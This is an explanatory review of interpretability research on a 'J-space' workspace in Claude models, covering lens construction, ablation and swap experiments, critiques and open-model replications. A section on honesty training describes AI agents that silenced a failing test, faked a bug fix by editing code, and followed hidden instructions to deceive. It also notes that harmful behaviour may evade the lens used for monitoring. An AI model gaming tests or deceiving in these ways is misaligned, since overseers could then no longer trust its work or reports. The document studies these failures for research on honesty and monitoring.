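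$$v_{\text{before}} = v_{\text{after}} + \sum_n a_n\,(o_n \cdot v_{\text{after}})\,i_n$$

The vector is partly made of the input weights of neurons in the next block, which is the block whose response the gain measures.

In a toy case, a residual stream has 1,000 numbers, and the first is the score for "spider". A single component reads the second number and adds three times its value to the first. Before this component, the J-lens vector for "spider" is $(1,3,0,\dots,0)$. Scaled to length 1, this vector makes the component output about 2.8. In a typical random direction of length 1, the second number is about 0.02, so the component outputs about 0.06. The gain, which is the ratio of these outputs, is about 44, even though only one component reads the vector and uses it in only one way. The gain would be lower in a real block, where thousands of neurons also respond to random directions,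 but the example shows that a gain of 10 doesn't require broadcast.

The controls only partly answer the objection. The rotated copy preserves the lengths of the J-lens vectors and the angles between them, so it shows that their clustering doesn't explain the relaying. But rotation also destroys their connection to the output, so the rotated vectors would do badly even if the objection were correct. The model does use the neurons' output directions, but they weren't selected for their influence on its words either.

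The autoencoder features are a better control because they come from a separate network trained to reconstruct activations without the lens. Their results show that strong responses are not limited to the exact J-lens vectors. However, the researchers used the lens to sort the features into groups, and a feature that points close to a J-lens vector will share many of its effects. A more direct control would use directions that have as large an average effect on the final layer as the J-lens vectors but do not favour any particular word. If J-lens vectors still had more readers and better relays, selection for influence could not fully explain the difference.

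The drop in reports is harder to attribute to selection, because the researchers chose the heads using the weights and measured the reports separately. The country swaps are the best evidence against a selection effect, because the lens's definition doesn't imply that the "China" vector will produce "Beijing" for one question and "Asia" for another.

Butlin, Shiller and colleagues also point out that the scores for heads are averages. Faithfulness is an average of reciprocal ranks. A head gets 1 if the right word's vector is the best match and 0.5 if it comes second. Before the correction for random directions, a head that relays half the vocabulary perfectly and loses the rest would score about 0.5, as would one that always puts the right word second. So we can't tell from the average whether the heads cover only fragments of the J-space or transmit it imperfectly. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues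 would find heads with broader coverage and higher fidelity more convincing.

One head may be too narrow to cover everything. Most of the broadcast heads are in the first half of the workspace band, where the J-lens vectors occupy fewer dimensions and one head can carry a larger share of them. In higher layers, several heads would have to provide coverage together, and researchers would need to show that they deliver content to the same later operations.

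### Private copies or a common format

Even a perfect result on the country swaps would leave one alternative. A model might keep a separate copy of the country for each operation, as in this toy residual stream with six numbers:

$$v_{\text{France}} = (1,1,1,0,0,0), \qquad v_{\text{China}} = (0,0,0,1,1,1)$$

Suppose the component that looks up capitals reads the first and fourth numbers, the one for languages reads the second and fifth, and the one for continents reads the third and sixth, with a copy of France in each pair. If all three copies make the model more likely to say "France", the J-lens combines them into one vector. Swapping that vector for China's then changes all three answers, even though each component reads a separate copy rather than the common store a workspace is supposed to have.

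To rule this out, researchers would have to identify the components that perform each lookup and find the direction along which each one reads the country. If the lookups used a common format, those directions would be nearly the same, whereas in the toy model they are at right angles. They could then replace France with China in the input to the capital lookup alone, leaving the residual stream unchanged for everything else. This should change the capital but not the language. Repeating the test for the other lookups would trace a separate path from the shared content to each lookup that uses it. The test would also have to include operations less alike than these three lookups.

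Gurnee and colleagues built a graph of the arithmetic example in which the nodes are J-lens vectors and the connections estimate how much each affects the next. The node for 42 receives input from the nodes for 21 and "doubled", as we would expect. But the 2 in the prompt never appears as a node, and most of the influence on the answer passes through nodes that collect everything outside the J-space. To support broadcast, a similar graph for a country would need to show one France node feeding several lookups, with much less of the influence coming from outside the J-space.

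## Whether only some tasks depend on the decoded content

Workspace theory predicts that some processing doesn't use the workspace. An experienced driver can change gear while thinking about dinner, but has to think about the gears to explain them to a learner. If the J-space works like this, changing its contents should affect some uses of a piece of information but not others, a property called selectivity.

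In the simplest case, the information takes two routes. Let $x$ be what a model has worked out about a passage's language. One part of the model uses $x$ directly to choose the next word. Another copies it into a label $z$, which the model uses to answer questions about the language:

$$\text{next word} = f(x), \qquad z = x, \qquad \text{answer} = g(z)$$

Changing $z$ alters the answer but not the next word. A lens that reads $z$ shows "Spanish" in both cases.

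### The same readout in four tasks

Gurnee and colleagues tested eight passages, none of which named the language it was written in. One was the Spanish passage that Claude continued in Spanish after a swap to "French". The four kinds of task were naming the language, inferring something from it, continuing the text, and detecting a switch to another language partway through. In every case, the researchers swapped the language's J-lens vector for another language's at the tokens of the question.

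| Task for the Spanish passage | Normal answer | Answer after the swap to French |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Yes |

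Across the eight passages, reports and inferences changed to match the swap on essentially every trial, while continuation and detection hardly changed. Yet the language's name appeared in the readouts about equally often in all four kinds of task. Identical readouts can therefore have different causal roles, and only an intervention can distinguish those roles.

The two unaffected tasks differ in how strong their evidence is. Claude's attention heads could still read the unaltered Spanish words both when it continued the passage and when it named the language. Only the language it named followed the swapped label, which suggests that the two tasks use different routes. Making the swap at the passage's own tokens would be a stricter test of the continuation.

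Detection is a weaker case because its correct answer may be the same before and after the swap. A Spanish passage containing a French sentence could activate both labels, say with coordinates $(4,2)$. The swap turns these into $(2,4)$, which still indicates two languages, so a model that relied entirely on the labels could still answer "Yes". Ablating both labels would avoid this problem.

### A count that appears when a question needs it

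In the language experiment, the label was present whether or not the model used it, but line lengths behave differently. To continue a text that wraps at a fixed width, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude eleven such passages and asked it to continue the text, state a line's length, or give the first letter of that number.

In one example, Claude broke the line at about the right column while continuing the text, but the readouts contained no numbers. When asked for the length, it answered "46", and numbers appeared in the readouts at 20 positions. They appeared at even more positions when it had to give only the first letter of the length, "F", even though it never output a number. The researchers then swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties. The stated length changed to 65, rather than the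 expected 66, and the first letter changed to "S", but the line break did not move. The other passages gave much the same results.

The swap did not move the line break, but this is weak evidence by itself, because a swap does almost nothing when neither number is active. The stronger evidence is that Claude wrapped the text correctly with no readable count in the J-space. Since the model used the count, it must have represented it in a format that the lens does not show.

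This limits what a lens can monitor. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour might also run without appearing in the J-space if training has reinforced it enough.

### What instructions can change

A question can affect the readouts at a passage's tokens only if it comes before the passage, because attention doesn't carry information from later tokens to earlier ones. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues put two questions before the same passage. When Claude had to predict the next word, it correctly chose an adjective, "unacceptable", but "adjective" never appeared in the readouts. When it had to name the next word's part of speech, related tokens appeared at three positions. Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern for verb tense, British or American spelling, and tone. Claude's predictions fitted the passage in every case, so it was using the property whether or not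 the label appeared in the readouts.

Direct instructions affected the readout too. When Claude was told to think about citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" ranked first over a range of layers. When it was told to think about $3^2 - 2$ instead, the readout went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" at successively higher layers.

It is less clear how far Claude controls these contents, since merely mentioning the concept had nearly the same effect. Telling Claude not to think about the concept also made little difference. The best evidence of control is that the concept appeared much less often when the prompt mentioned it as irrelevant to the task.

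Another experiment compared the J-space with the rest of the activation. The researchers showed Claude some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. They measured the activation of "python" in the J-lens. They also built a probe that distinguishes real Python from JavaScript, then removed the probe's J-space component. They did the same for tense, part of speech and capitalisation, with 24 examples of each.

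The instruction to imagine a property typically raised the J-lens measure by several standard deviations but moved the probe by no more than about one, whereas real examples of the property moved the probe by three to six. A sentence written in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. The label and the underlying property can therefore vary separately. However, part of the label's rise may come from the instruction's use of the word "Python", and neither measurement shows which tasks depend on which representation.

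### Fourteen tasks with much of the J-space removed

To test that dependence more broadly, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token position. Their light, medium and heavy ablations covered progressively wider ranges of layers. They spared the ten most likely next tokens from an undisturbed run, so that the ablation would disrupt reasoning without simply blocking the answer.

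Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on two-hop questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero, but it changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary text much less. Where those predictions did change, the model had often lost something it had inferred from the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. It still wrote fluently, but more generically.

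The researchers then tested 14 tasks, counting the same maths problems twice, with and without written working:

| Effect of ablation on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even when heavy | Classifying sentiment; judging whether a sentence is acceptable; picking the odd one out; multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU); finding an answer in a supplied text (SQuAD) |
| Scores well below those of the intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model | Two-hop questions; trivia questions (TriviaQA); analogies; decoding a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet; translation; summaries; sonnets |
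| Much less harm with written working than without | Maths word problems (GSM8K) |

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing out the working helps because the model can record intermediate results in the text instead of holding them in the J-space. The comparison uses the same problems in both conditions, so the subject matter cannot explain the difference. But written working also divides a problem into easier steps, and damage of any kind may impair easier steps less.

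The form of the answer may matter too. Most of the tasks that the model could still do after the ablation involve choosing among options or copying from a text, while many of those it did worse on require it to compose an answer. J-lens vectors promote words that the model may say later, and the researchers spared only likely *next* tokens. The ablation could therefore remove a word that the model needs three tokens later in a translation, whereas a one-letter answer has no later words to remove. The loss of later words cannot explain the failure on two-hop questions, where the answer comes next, but it could account for some of the damage to sonnets and summaries.

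### Why a single dissociation is not enough

Neuropsychologists face the same problem when they infer how the brain is organised from the effects of injuries. In a single dissociation, an injury impairs one task and spares another. This may mean that the tasks rely on different mechanisms, or only that the impaired task is harder.

Suppose that all tasks depend only on the general quality of the model's activations, which is 100 in the intact model. Two-hop questions need a quality of 80 and sentiment classification needs 40. An ablation that lowers the quality to 60 will ruin performance on two-hop questions but not on sentiment classification, even though both use the same mechanism.

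A double dissociation adds the opposite case. Some patients with amnesia can repeat a string of digits but cannot learn a list of words, while other patients can learn the list but repeat only a digit or two. A single scale of difficulty cannot produce both patterns. In the example with one quantity, any damage that lowers the quality below 40 also lowers it below 80, so sentiment classification can never fail alone.

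The battery gives only a single dissociation, but some of its results count against the simplest account based on difficulty. After ablation, Sonnet 4.5 fell well below Haiku 4.5 on some tasks and stayed close to its own normal level on others, whereas we might expect it to score like Haiku if ablation merely made it a weaker model. Many exam questions are also harder for people than naming the capital of a country that makes champagne. However, a task's difficulty for a smaller model or a person may differ from its sensitivity to damage.

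Small errors in each step cannot easily explain the two-hop result either. If each of two lookups independently succeeds with probability $p$, both succeed with probability $p^2$. Accuracy would be about 90% at $p = 0.95$, and would fall to 5% only if $p$ were about 0.22. Testing each lookup separately under the same ablation would show whether the model loses the facts themselves or the ability to pass the result of one lookup to the next.

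Dehaene and Naccache describe preliminary results from a task in which the first word of a sequence determines the last. For instance, "river" always comes last if "violin" comes first. Ablating the J-space impaired the prediction when many words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent. They see a parallel with human conditioning, which requires awareness when there is a gap between two stimuli. But this is another single dissociation, and a longer gap could simply make the task harder.

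### What the random directions rule out

Gurnee and colleagues also ablated random directions at medium strength and compared the effects on two-hop questions and ordinary text, to test whether removing any ten directions would disrupt reasoning. This is a demanding test only if the two ablations remove similar amounts of the activation. In a residual stream with 5,000 dimensions, ten random directions contain on average $10/5000$, or 0.2%, of an activation's squared length. The ten most active J-lens vectors will usually contain more.

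In a different experiment, the researchers asked whether the size of the change mattered when Claude described its stream of thought. Ablating the J-space made the descriptions more detached and mechanical. Equally large changes along other directions, including those of autoencoder features, left the style nearly unchanged, so the size of the change does not explain that effect. The researchers did not report the same control for the 14 tasks, so it is unclear whether reasoning is especially sensitive to the J-space or to any large change in meaningful content.

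### The missing reverse case

The complementary result would be that damage outside the J-space harms automatic tasks but spares reasoning. There is already evidence for the part about reasoning. On two-hop questions, swapping the part of a concept's representation outside the J-space redirected the answer much less often than swapping the part inside it. Swapping the outside part would still have to disrupt an automatic task, for example by making Claude continue a Spanish passage in French.

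A double dissociation may be hard to obtain if the two routes share a source. In the equations at the start of this section, the label $z$ is a copy of $x$, so damaging $x$ changes both the next word and the answer, even though only the answer depends on $z$. Similarly, if Claude gets its stated line length from the count it uses for wrapping, destroying that count will disrupt both the wrapping and the stated length. The lack of a double dissociation would then be due to the order of the steps and would not be evidence against selectivity.

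A researcher could get around this by letting the model form the label and then damaging the underlying representation only in later layers. If the model still gave the correct length but broke the line in the wrong place, it would be using separate representations by that point.

The experiment on naming or avoiding an implied country found a double dissociation within the J-space. Ablating the country's vector in early workspace layers harmed only avoidance, while ablating it in late layers harmed naming and helped avoidance. These results can't be explained by one task simply being more fragile. They show that the same J-lens vector has different roles in early and late layers, but not that the J-space is separate from automatic processing.

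### When "automatic" becomes circular

Gurnee and colleagues say that independence from the J-space could serve as an operational definition of automaticity in a language model. The claim that a model can still do automatic tasks after J-space ablation would then be true whatever the experiments find, because any task the model could still do would be classed as automatic and any other task as flexible.

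The language and line-length experiments are not circular in this way. The researchers expected continuation to be automatic and reporting to be flexible because of what the tasks involve, and the swap results could have contradicted this expectation. One possible criterion that does not mention ablation is that the J-space is needed when the model has to pass an intermediate result to whichever process the context calls for. This would explain why giving the first letter of a line's length uses the J-space and wrapping the line does not.

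The criterion fits the battery less well. Picking the odd one out seems to require finding what the other items have in common and then using it, yet performance on this task held up. Performance on trivia questions fell sharply, although Gurnee and colleagues count one-step factual recall among the automatic tasks. Some trivia questions may contain a hidden extra step, and some odd-one-out questions may need only a rough comparison, but explanations added after the results cannot test the criterion. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks for which the distinction seemed clear, and that they cannot yet predict whether a given computation will use the J-space.

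## From accessible content to a shared workspace

A model could need the J-space for reporting, inference and reasoning without having a single system that handles all three. In their invited commentary, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues separate three claims that readers of the Anthropic paper could easily merge. The weakest is that the model has a *privileged set* of representations, which it can report, adjust on instruction and reason with, unlike most of its representations. A stronger claim is that it has a *privileged stream*, which is a privileged set unified by something such as mechanisms that control how all its members enter and what they affect. The strongest is that it has a *global workspace*, which is a privileged stream with the structure described by global workspace theory, where specialised modules compete for entry and all receive the contents.

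### A privileged set

Butlin, Shiller and colleagues find strong support for a privileged set of representations. Gurnee and colleagues chose the J-lens vectors only for their average effect on the model's words, but swapping these vectors also redirects the model's inferences, and instructions change which vectors are active.

Each member of the set should have several of these abilities, but most experiments tested one at a time. Swaps of plain J-lens vectors succeeded on 88% of report trials and 60% of two-hop questions. If both tests had used the same 100 concepts, between 48 and 60 would have passed both. But the tests used different concepts and different measures of success, so the true overlap could be smaller. Numbers already look like a partial exception, because swaps of computed sums worked but none of the 48 swaps of number words did at normal strength.

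### What would turn the set into a stream

To show what the second claim adds, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues imagine a model in which some representations are accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing. The two kinds have little influence on each other and affect reasoning in different ways. Such a model could still have a privileged set. They don't consider the example realistic.

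Let $x$ be an intermediate result in a sum, $y$ a planned rhyme, and $u$ the text. In the divided model, the next layer computes

$$x' = f(x,u), \qquad y' = g(y,u)$$

In a unified stream, each new content can depend on both of the old ones:

$$x' = f(x,y,u), \qquad y' = g(x,y,u)$$

Finding two words in the same J-lens list doesn't by itself show that they come from a common system. If $x$ raises the score of "21" and $y$ raises the score of "light", the J-lens ranks both words in one list for either model, because each model picks every token from one vocabulary and its unembedding scores all words on the same scale. Swaps wouldn't distinguish the two models either, because changing "21" would alter the sum and changing "light" would alter the couplet in both.

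Researchers can tell the models apart by changing one content and measuring the effect on the other. In a stream, a demanding sum might keep the rhyme from entering, and disabling whatever carries sums might also disrupt rhymes.

There is some evidence of this kind. When Sonnet 4.5 held a concept in mind while doing a sum, the concept and the sum seldom appeared at the same token. That would be surprising if they belonged to separate systems, although ranked lists can exaggerate how rarely they appear together. Earlier contents also shape later ones, as when 21 leads to 42 and then to 49. But this could happen in the divided model too, since $x$ affects only later values of $x$. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues point out that such chains don't show holistic influence, in which everything in the stream affects what comes next.

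The attention heads that relay J-lens vectors most faithfully are a candidate for a shared mechanism. Switching them off sharply reduced reports of injected concepts. Gurnee and colleagues found that doing so also reproduced about a third of the change in style that J-space ablation causes when the model narrates its stream of thought. Both behaviours depend on these heads, but they both involve the model describing its own state. The case for a single stream would be much stronger if the model also failed at sums and couplets with these heads off. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues see signs of unification but are not convinced that a stream exists.

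### Modules, and what "global" means without them

A workspace in the theory's sense connects modules that do sophisticated work independently and in parallel. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence of such modules outside the J-space. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues suggest that Claude may instead consist of many circuits that differ widely in how much they do and how closely they are connected.

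It is also unclear what global broadcast would mean in a system without modules. The theory requires each computation to take place inside a module that receives the workspace's contents, though the computation itself need not use them directly. If a system has ten modules and a content reaches eight, we can say how far the broadcast falls short. With thousands of overlapping circuits, there is no clear total to measure against, and many circuits may neither receive the content nor belong to anything that does. Gurnee and colleagues measured broad influence on later computation, which is a weaker property than global broadcast.

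To find modules, researchers would have to look for groups of components that exchange far more information with each other than with the rest of the model. If a group is a module, ablating it should remove one ability and leave the others intact.

Butlin, Shiller and colleagues do not treat the lack of modules as decisive. The modular picture of the human brain is contested and probably idealised, and some of the theory's requirements may apply only to humans. They accept the name "global workspace" for the structure Anthropic found but stress that it differs from the one in the traditional theory.

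### How content gets in

Questions about a passage can bring labels such as "adjective" into the readouts, but Gurnee and colleagues have not identified the mechanism.

Several mechanisms would fit these results. Let $p_1$ be the part of speech and $p_2$ the tense, and let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be 1 when the question asks for that property and 0 otherwise. The model could have a separate gate for each label:

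$$z_1 = q_1 p_1, \qquad z_2 = q_2 p_2$$

Asking for both properties would then let both labels in at full strength. With a shared mechanism, the labels could instead compete:

$$z_i = \frac{q_i}{q_1 + q_2}\,p_i$$

In this design, each label enters at full strength when requested alone and at half strength when both are requested. The model was asked about only one property at a time in the experiments, so the results cannot distinguish the two designs. Asking about both properties at once would help distinguish them, as would finding components that control the entry of both labels.

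In earlier work that Gurnee and colleagues cite, Bogdan and Lindsey found that a model stores a person's name or traits in one format while the text is about that person, and in another after the subject changes. The model can use only the first format to answer explicit questions. Changing format may therefore be part of how content becomes accessible, at least for facts of this type.

### Depth and written words in place of feedback

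A transformer lacks the recurrent loops that sustain the workspace's contents in the brain, but Gurnee and colleagues reply that its depth can do some of the same work. A recurrent network applies one function over and over, so three steps give $f(f(f(h)))$. A network with three layers computes

$$f_3(f_2(f_1(h)))$$

which is the same if all three layers compute $f$. The layers can also differ, so over a fixed number of steps, the layered network can do everything the recurrent one can and more.

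This proves that a transformer could imitate feedback, but not that Claude does. Suppose that a circuit at layer 20 looks up facts about animals, but the model computes "spider" only at layer 40. A brain could send that result back to the same circuit, whereas a transformer needs a second copy above layer 40 that training has to produce separately. If researchers found circuits doing this lookup at several depths, all reading the same J-space contents, they would have direct evidence that depth substitutes for feedback.

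For longer deliberation, the model can write down an intermediate result and read it back as input, which sends it through all the layers again. There is no fixed limit on the number of steps, but each written token passes on little information. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 17$ bits, while the residual stream contains thousands of numbers. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this constraint and contrast it with the human workspace, where a person can develop a thought without putting it into words. When Claude answers "8", it never writes "spider", so that intermediate result never returns to the lowest layers.

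Dehaene and Naccache agree that a transformer's depth and the tokens it writes may make it more like the brain, and they cite the layer-by-layer arithmetic as a serial computation. They still count recurrence as a key difference, because a transformer only reacts to input while the brain's activity continues on its own.

### Why Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark

Despite the differences, Dehaene and Naccache consider the work a landmark because it gives their theory a testable, mechanistic version. Neuroscientists cannot replace one thought in a person's workspace with another and watch the person's reasoning change, but Gurnee and colleagues did the equivalent in Claude. Nobody designed the J-space, and Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a workspace may be a general solution that brains and artificial networks both reach when they have to chain steps, reuse results and report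 on their own processing. The two cases aren't fully independent, though, because Claude learned from human-written text.

Dehaene and Naccache judge the parallel by function, using two criteria that Dehaene and two co-authors distinguished in 2017: global availability (the ability to select information for flexible use) and self-monitoring. They think the J-space meets the first and shows preliminary signs of the second. For example, when Gurnee and colleagues told Claude not to think about something, words beginning with "fail" appeared in the readouts on 93% of trials, compared with 17% in the same model before its training as an assistant. It is unclear whether the model was detecting its failure or only responding to the instruction.

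For the same reason, Dehaene and Naccache give little weight to anatomy. Their theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons with long-distance connections, whereas the J-space is spread over ordinary units that also carry other content. They regard this difference as an implementation detail, important in neuroscience but largely irrelevant to what a machine can do.

They conclude that training separates encapsulated modules from a workspace, but the experiments support only a narrower parallel, the distinction between content that a system can use flexibly and routine processing that doesn't rely on that content.

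### The deflationary objection

Some critics think the match is too broad to support workspace theory at all. An autoregressive language model predicts each token from the tokens before it, and training adjusts its weights only through their effect on those predictions. Any network that has learned the task should therefore contain activity aligned with its future output, and a lens that ranks directions by their average effect on output will find it. If the lens finds such activity in every trained network, finding it in a particular network is almost no evidence that the network has a workspace.

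Suppose that 95% of networks with a workspace would give readable readouts, and so would 90% of those without one. For someone who starts out undecided, seeing readable readouts raises the probability of a workspace from 50% to

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.90} \approx 51\%$$

The consciousness researcher Erik Hoel raises a similar objection in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (The Intrinsic Perspective). He says the lens measures "smeared reportability", an average tendency to influence what the model says. In his plainer descriptions of the workspace-like properties, ignition is the model committing to one interpretation of an ambiguous input, and broadcast means that later layers are more likely to use highly reportable information. He suggests that the J-space itself might be a fairly constant transformation of internal activity into output,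 which begins at some layer and accumulates from there.

A commenter on Hoel's article, who writes as an AI researcher, makes a different deflationary argument. The commenter expects any network that chains steps efficiently to keep its intermediate results in a readable format and reuse them. The commenter thinks this explains every result in the paper, and that only sharp ignition would have been evidence of a workspace.

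The two deflationary accounts predict different results:

| Result in Claude | Does alignment with future output predict it? | Does efficient reuse predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Steering along a word's vector makes the model more likely to say the word | Yes | Yes |
| Putting 63 in place of 21 favours the answer 133, but in place of 42 it favours 70 | No | Yes |
| One swap of France for China changes the capital, the language and the continent | No | Yes |
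| Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changes which author the model names, but not the language it continues in | No | Yes, if routine work has its own format |
| A held concept and the answer to a sum seldom share a token | No | No |

The Spanish result is hard to explain by output alignment. The model doesn't have to say "Spanish" to continue in Spanish or to name García Márquez, yet only the García Márquez answer changed. The avoidance experiment is even harder to explain this way, because ablating the "France" vector in early workspace layers made the model more likely to say "France" when told to avoid it.

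Efficient reuse is more a part of the workspace account than a rival to it. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a workspace would probably be useful, because a model could write a result once in a format that many processes can read, but they did not think it obvious that language models would have one. The workspace account adds that the reused contents share a capacity limit and a means of entry, which the stream claim requires. The main evidence for this addition is the experiment with two simultaneous tasks and the sharp switch between countries, but ordinary stacked layers can also produce a sharp switch.

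Dehaene and Naccache defend the theory partly on the grounds that its competitors offer fewer concrete guidelines about what to look for. The avoidance experiment, for instance, adapts a test that psychologists use on people. Such guidelines are a good reason to use the theory in designing experiments, although another theory may still explain the results.

Hoel grants that one finding, the sharp division of Sonnet 4.5's layers into early, middle and late groups, is not entirely built into the lens. Neighbouring layers will have similar J-lens vectors in any model, because their Jacobians pass through nearly all the same later layers, but this similarity does not explain sharp boundaries. Hoel cites an outside analysis that found no such division in open models, many of which can reason in several steps. He notes that the analysis was not an exact replication. If its result holds up, multi-step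 reasoning doesn't require that division.

### Training what the model would say if asked

Gurnee and colleagues also used the workspace account to make a prediction about training. If a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say, then training it to say something different about a situation should also change how it behaves in that situation, even when nobody asks it to comment. They tested this on Haiku 4.5 with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

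The researchers had the model work on 10,000 tasks from Anthropic's training environments and stopped it at a random point in each. In one case, it had just silenced a failing test by making a form's save function do nothing but return "False". At each stopping point, they inserted a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To get suitable answers, they showed the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, which states the values the company wants Claude to have, and asked it to reflect on the situation. They then deleted the principles from the examples and trained the model to produce the reflection, but not the preceding work.

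Neither benchmark included a request for a reflection. The first used 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and faked one by editing the code, and the model had to write a brief progress summary. The second used 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive, such as by overstating a client's legal risk to increase the fee. A language model graded the answers from 0 for full disclosure to 1 for active deception.

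After the training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the readouts before the model answered. The researchers took the words that had increased most, kept those related to ethics and reflection (176 for the first benchmark and 63 for the second), and ablated their J-lens vectors.

| Average score (lower is more honest) | Faked bug | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
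| Original model | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Trained model | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Original model with ablation | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Trained model with ablation | 0.22 | 0.23 |

On the faked bugs, the ablation removed nearly all of the improvement, reducing the difference between the two models from 0.18 to 0.03. On the hidden instructions, it made the original model more deceptive as well, so the fair comparison is between the two ablated models. They differed by 0.25, compared with 0.33 before ablation, so about three quarters of the improvement remained. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the remaining improvement depends on words outside their list or on changes that the lens doesn't detect.

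Rival accounts predict much of this. They all predict the new readouts, because learning to write reflections changes how the model processes the preceding text and makes words like "honest" more likely later on, which is the tendency the J-lens measures. The change in behaviour is more informative. In the divided model described earlier, if reflections used only $x$ and progress summaries used only $y$, training the reflections through $x$ would not affect the summaries. The change is therefore evidence against such a complete separation, but efficient reuse predicts it as well as a workspace does.

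A simpler possibility is that a model trained on thousands of passages about honesty becomes more honest in general. Researchers could check this by attaching the same reflections to the wrong transcripts. This should reduce the gain in honesty only if the gain depends on bringing the right concepts to mind in the right situation.

The ablation also needs a control that Gurnee and colleagues did not report, an equally large ablation of unrelated directions in the trained model. The original model's unchanged score on the faked bugs cannot fully replace this control, because the ethics-related directions were less active in that model, so the ablation probably removed less.

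Both benchmarks score what the model writes to someone else, and the reflections are similar in kind. A model that has learned to admit a faked fix when asked to reflect may simply do the same when asked for a summary. The model's actions would be a harder test of the prediction about silent reasoning. One training example stops just after the model has located a failing check, and the reflection expresses doubt about the impulse to delete it. Researchers could put the trained model in similar situations, without asking it to reflect or summarize, and count how often it deletes the check.

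## Independent replications and the evidence each architectural claim needs

Gurnee and colleagues ran nearly all their experiments on Claude, whose weights only Anthropic can inspect, so outside researchers have to test the claims on open models. According to *J-Space*, Anthropic released its code, and the interpretability site Neuronpedia published ready-made lenses for dozens of such models. A failed replication on an open model is hard to interpret, because the model may be organised differently from Claude or may be unable to do the task.

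### A partial replication on Qwen

Nanda's team received a draft of the paper before publication and built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 text excerpts, compared with Anthropic's 1,000. They then repeated many of the experiments:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item that the model is about to report | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
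| Finding the intended spelling of a typo | Replicated |
| Finding a concept behind a prompt in another language | Replicated, in readouts and swaps |
| Finding a concept that a passage only evokes | Low scores, which the team still counts as a success |
| Grouping layers by the similarity of their J-lens vectors | Similar groups, but less distinct |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
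| Planned rhymes and multi-step arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda considers the core claims replicated. The team had to use some judgement on evoked concepts, because their test accepted only one word per passage, and they overrode its low score after looking at examples. The failure to replicate the arithmetic result matters more, because the sums that appear in order in Claude are some of the best evidence that a J-lens vector does more than promote a word, and Nanda finds them especially convincing. Nanda suspects that the team made a mistake or that Qwen is less capable. Repeating the test only on sums that Qwen solves without written working would rule out the second explanation.

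Nanda uses "the core claims" to mean that models store intermediate results in a "cognitive space" that serves as working memory, and that the J-lens finds this space better than the logit lens does. Nanda is persuaded of both claims but only somewhat persuaded that the lens is useful in practice, and takes no firm position on whether the space is analogous to a global workspace. Nanda expected such a space before reading the paper and so needed less evidence than a sceptic would.

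A replication can also fail because of a programming error. One safeguard is to push an activation slightly in some direction $u$, run the model, and compare the measured change with the one that the Jacobian predicts:

$$\frac{h_L(h_\ell + \varepsilon u) - h_L(h_\ell)}{\varepsilon} \approx J u$$

*JLence*, a reimplementation for four Qwen and Gemma models, includes a check of this kind, with agreement to within about 1% to 2%.

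Misunderstood instructions can also disrupt a test. In a comment under Anthropic's summary, a reader describes testing whether a Qwen model could hold a thought while copying a sentence. On the first attempt, the model stopped copying at the word "wooden" and listed sea creatures, so the reader had to specify that the copy should be verbatim.

### Five small models

In July 2026, an independent researcher investigated whether much smaller models show the same effects. The researcher set pass marks for four tests before collecting most of the data, and ran the tests on two GPT-2 models from 2019 and three Qwen3 models from 2025. One of the Qwen3 models was a base model, with no further training as an assistant.

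| Result | GPT-2 124M | GPT-2 355M | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 1.7B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to 90 two-step questions | 7 | 15 | 8 | 28 | 37 |
| Intermediate concept readable in those cases | 5 | 8 | 7 | 14 | 26 |
| Swap produced the expected new answer | 0 | 0 | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| Variance along the lens's top directions, relative to chance | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.97 | 2.14 | 2.00 |
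| Valid reports, out of 14, that were readable in the middle layers beforehand | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In GPT-2, the intermediate concept was often readable, but none of the 22 swaps worked. If swaps succeeded 40% of the time, roughly as in Qwen3, the chance of 22 straight failures would be $0.6^{22}$, or about one in 76,000. General ability doesn't explain the difference either, since the smallest Qwen3 model answered fewer questions correctly than the larger GPT-2 model. Only three of that Qwen3 model's eight swaps worked, but if three successes were distributed at random among the 30 trials on it and the two GPT-2 models, all three would fall on the Qwen3 model only 1.4% of the time.

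GPT-2 is therefore a useful negative control, because it shows that the swap test can fail even when the readout looks right. It is less clear why the test failed, but GPT-2 may have produced its few correct answers from word associations, without computing the intermediate concept. If so, the failed swaps reflect how it answered those questions and don't show whether it has a shared store.

The base model had the highest success rate, so the effect doesn't depend on training as an assistant. The researcher attributes it to modern pretraining but acknowledges that the data, architecture and tokenizer all changed between 2019 and 2025.

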